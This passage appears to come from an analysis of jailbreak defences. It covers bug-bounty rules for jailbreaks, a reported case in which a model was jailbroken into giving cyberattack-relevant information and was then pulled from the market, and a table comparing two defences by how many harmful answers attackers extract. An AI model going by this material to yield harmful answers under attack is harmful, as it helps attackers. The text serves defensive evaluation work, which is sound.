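OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty programme for safety problems, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). It runs private programmes for certain kinds of harm, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company's examples of what the public programme excludes, including jailbreaks that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. This sensibly filters out trivial reports, but problems must also be consistently reproducible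 to qualify, which would exclude a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred tries.

Governments may be less tolerant of narrow jailbreaks than developers are. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, US officials heard within days of Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not fix the problem at once, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity remained in dispute. If that description is right, a jailbreak that a count of universal attacks would exclude was enough to take a leading model off the market.

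### Choosing between two defences

Whether defence A or defence B is better depends on the purpose. Except where noted, the table assumes that both refuse the same share of legitimate messages and that all ten requests are equally severe.

| Situation | Evidence that matters most | Better defence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices need at least eight answers, and bans are hard to evade | Answers obtained before a ban | A (20% succeed, against 82% under B) |
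| Novices need at least eight answers, and new accounts are free | Time needed to collect the answers | A, but only because it slows attackers down |
| The harmful task needs all ten answers | Requests that no attack gets answered | B, because two of its requests never get an answer |
| A specialist needs one answer | Leakage on each request | B, by a small margin |
| Attacks spread online faster than the developer can block them | Best-single-attack coverage | A, because each attack gets only two answers |
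| The developer can quickly block any universal attack | Any-attack coverage without universal attacks | B, because nothing gets through once its one working attack is blocked |
| One request is far more dangerous than the rest | Leakage on that request | B if it is request 9 or 10, otherwise neither |
| The defences refuse different shares of legitimate messages | Leakage after adjusting both to the same rate | Unknown until the tester repeats the attacks |
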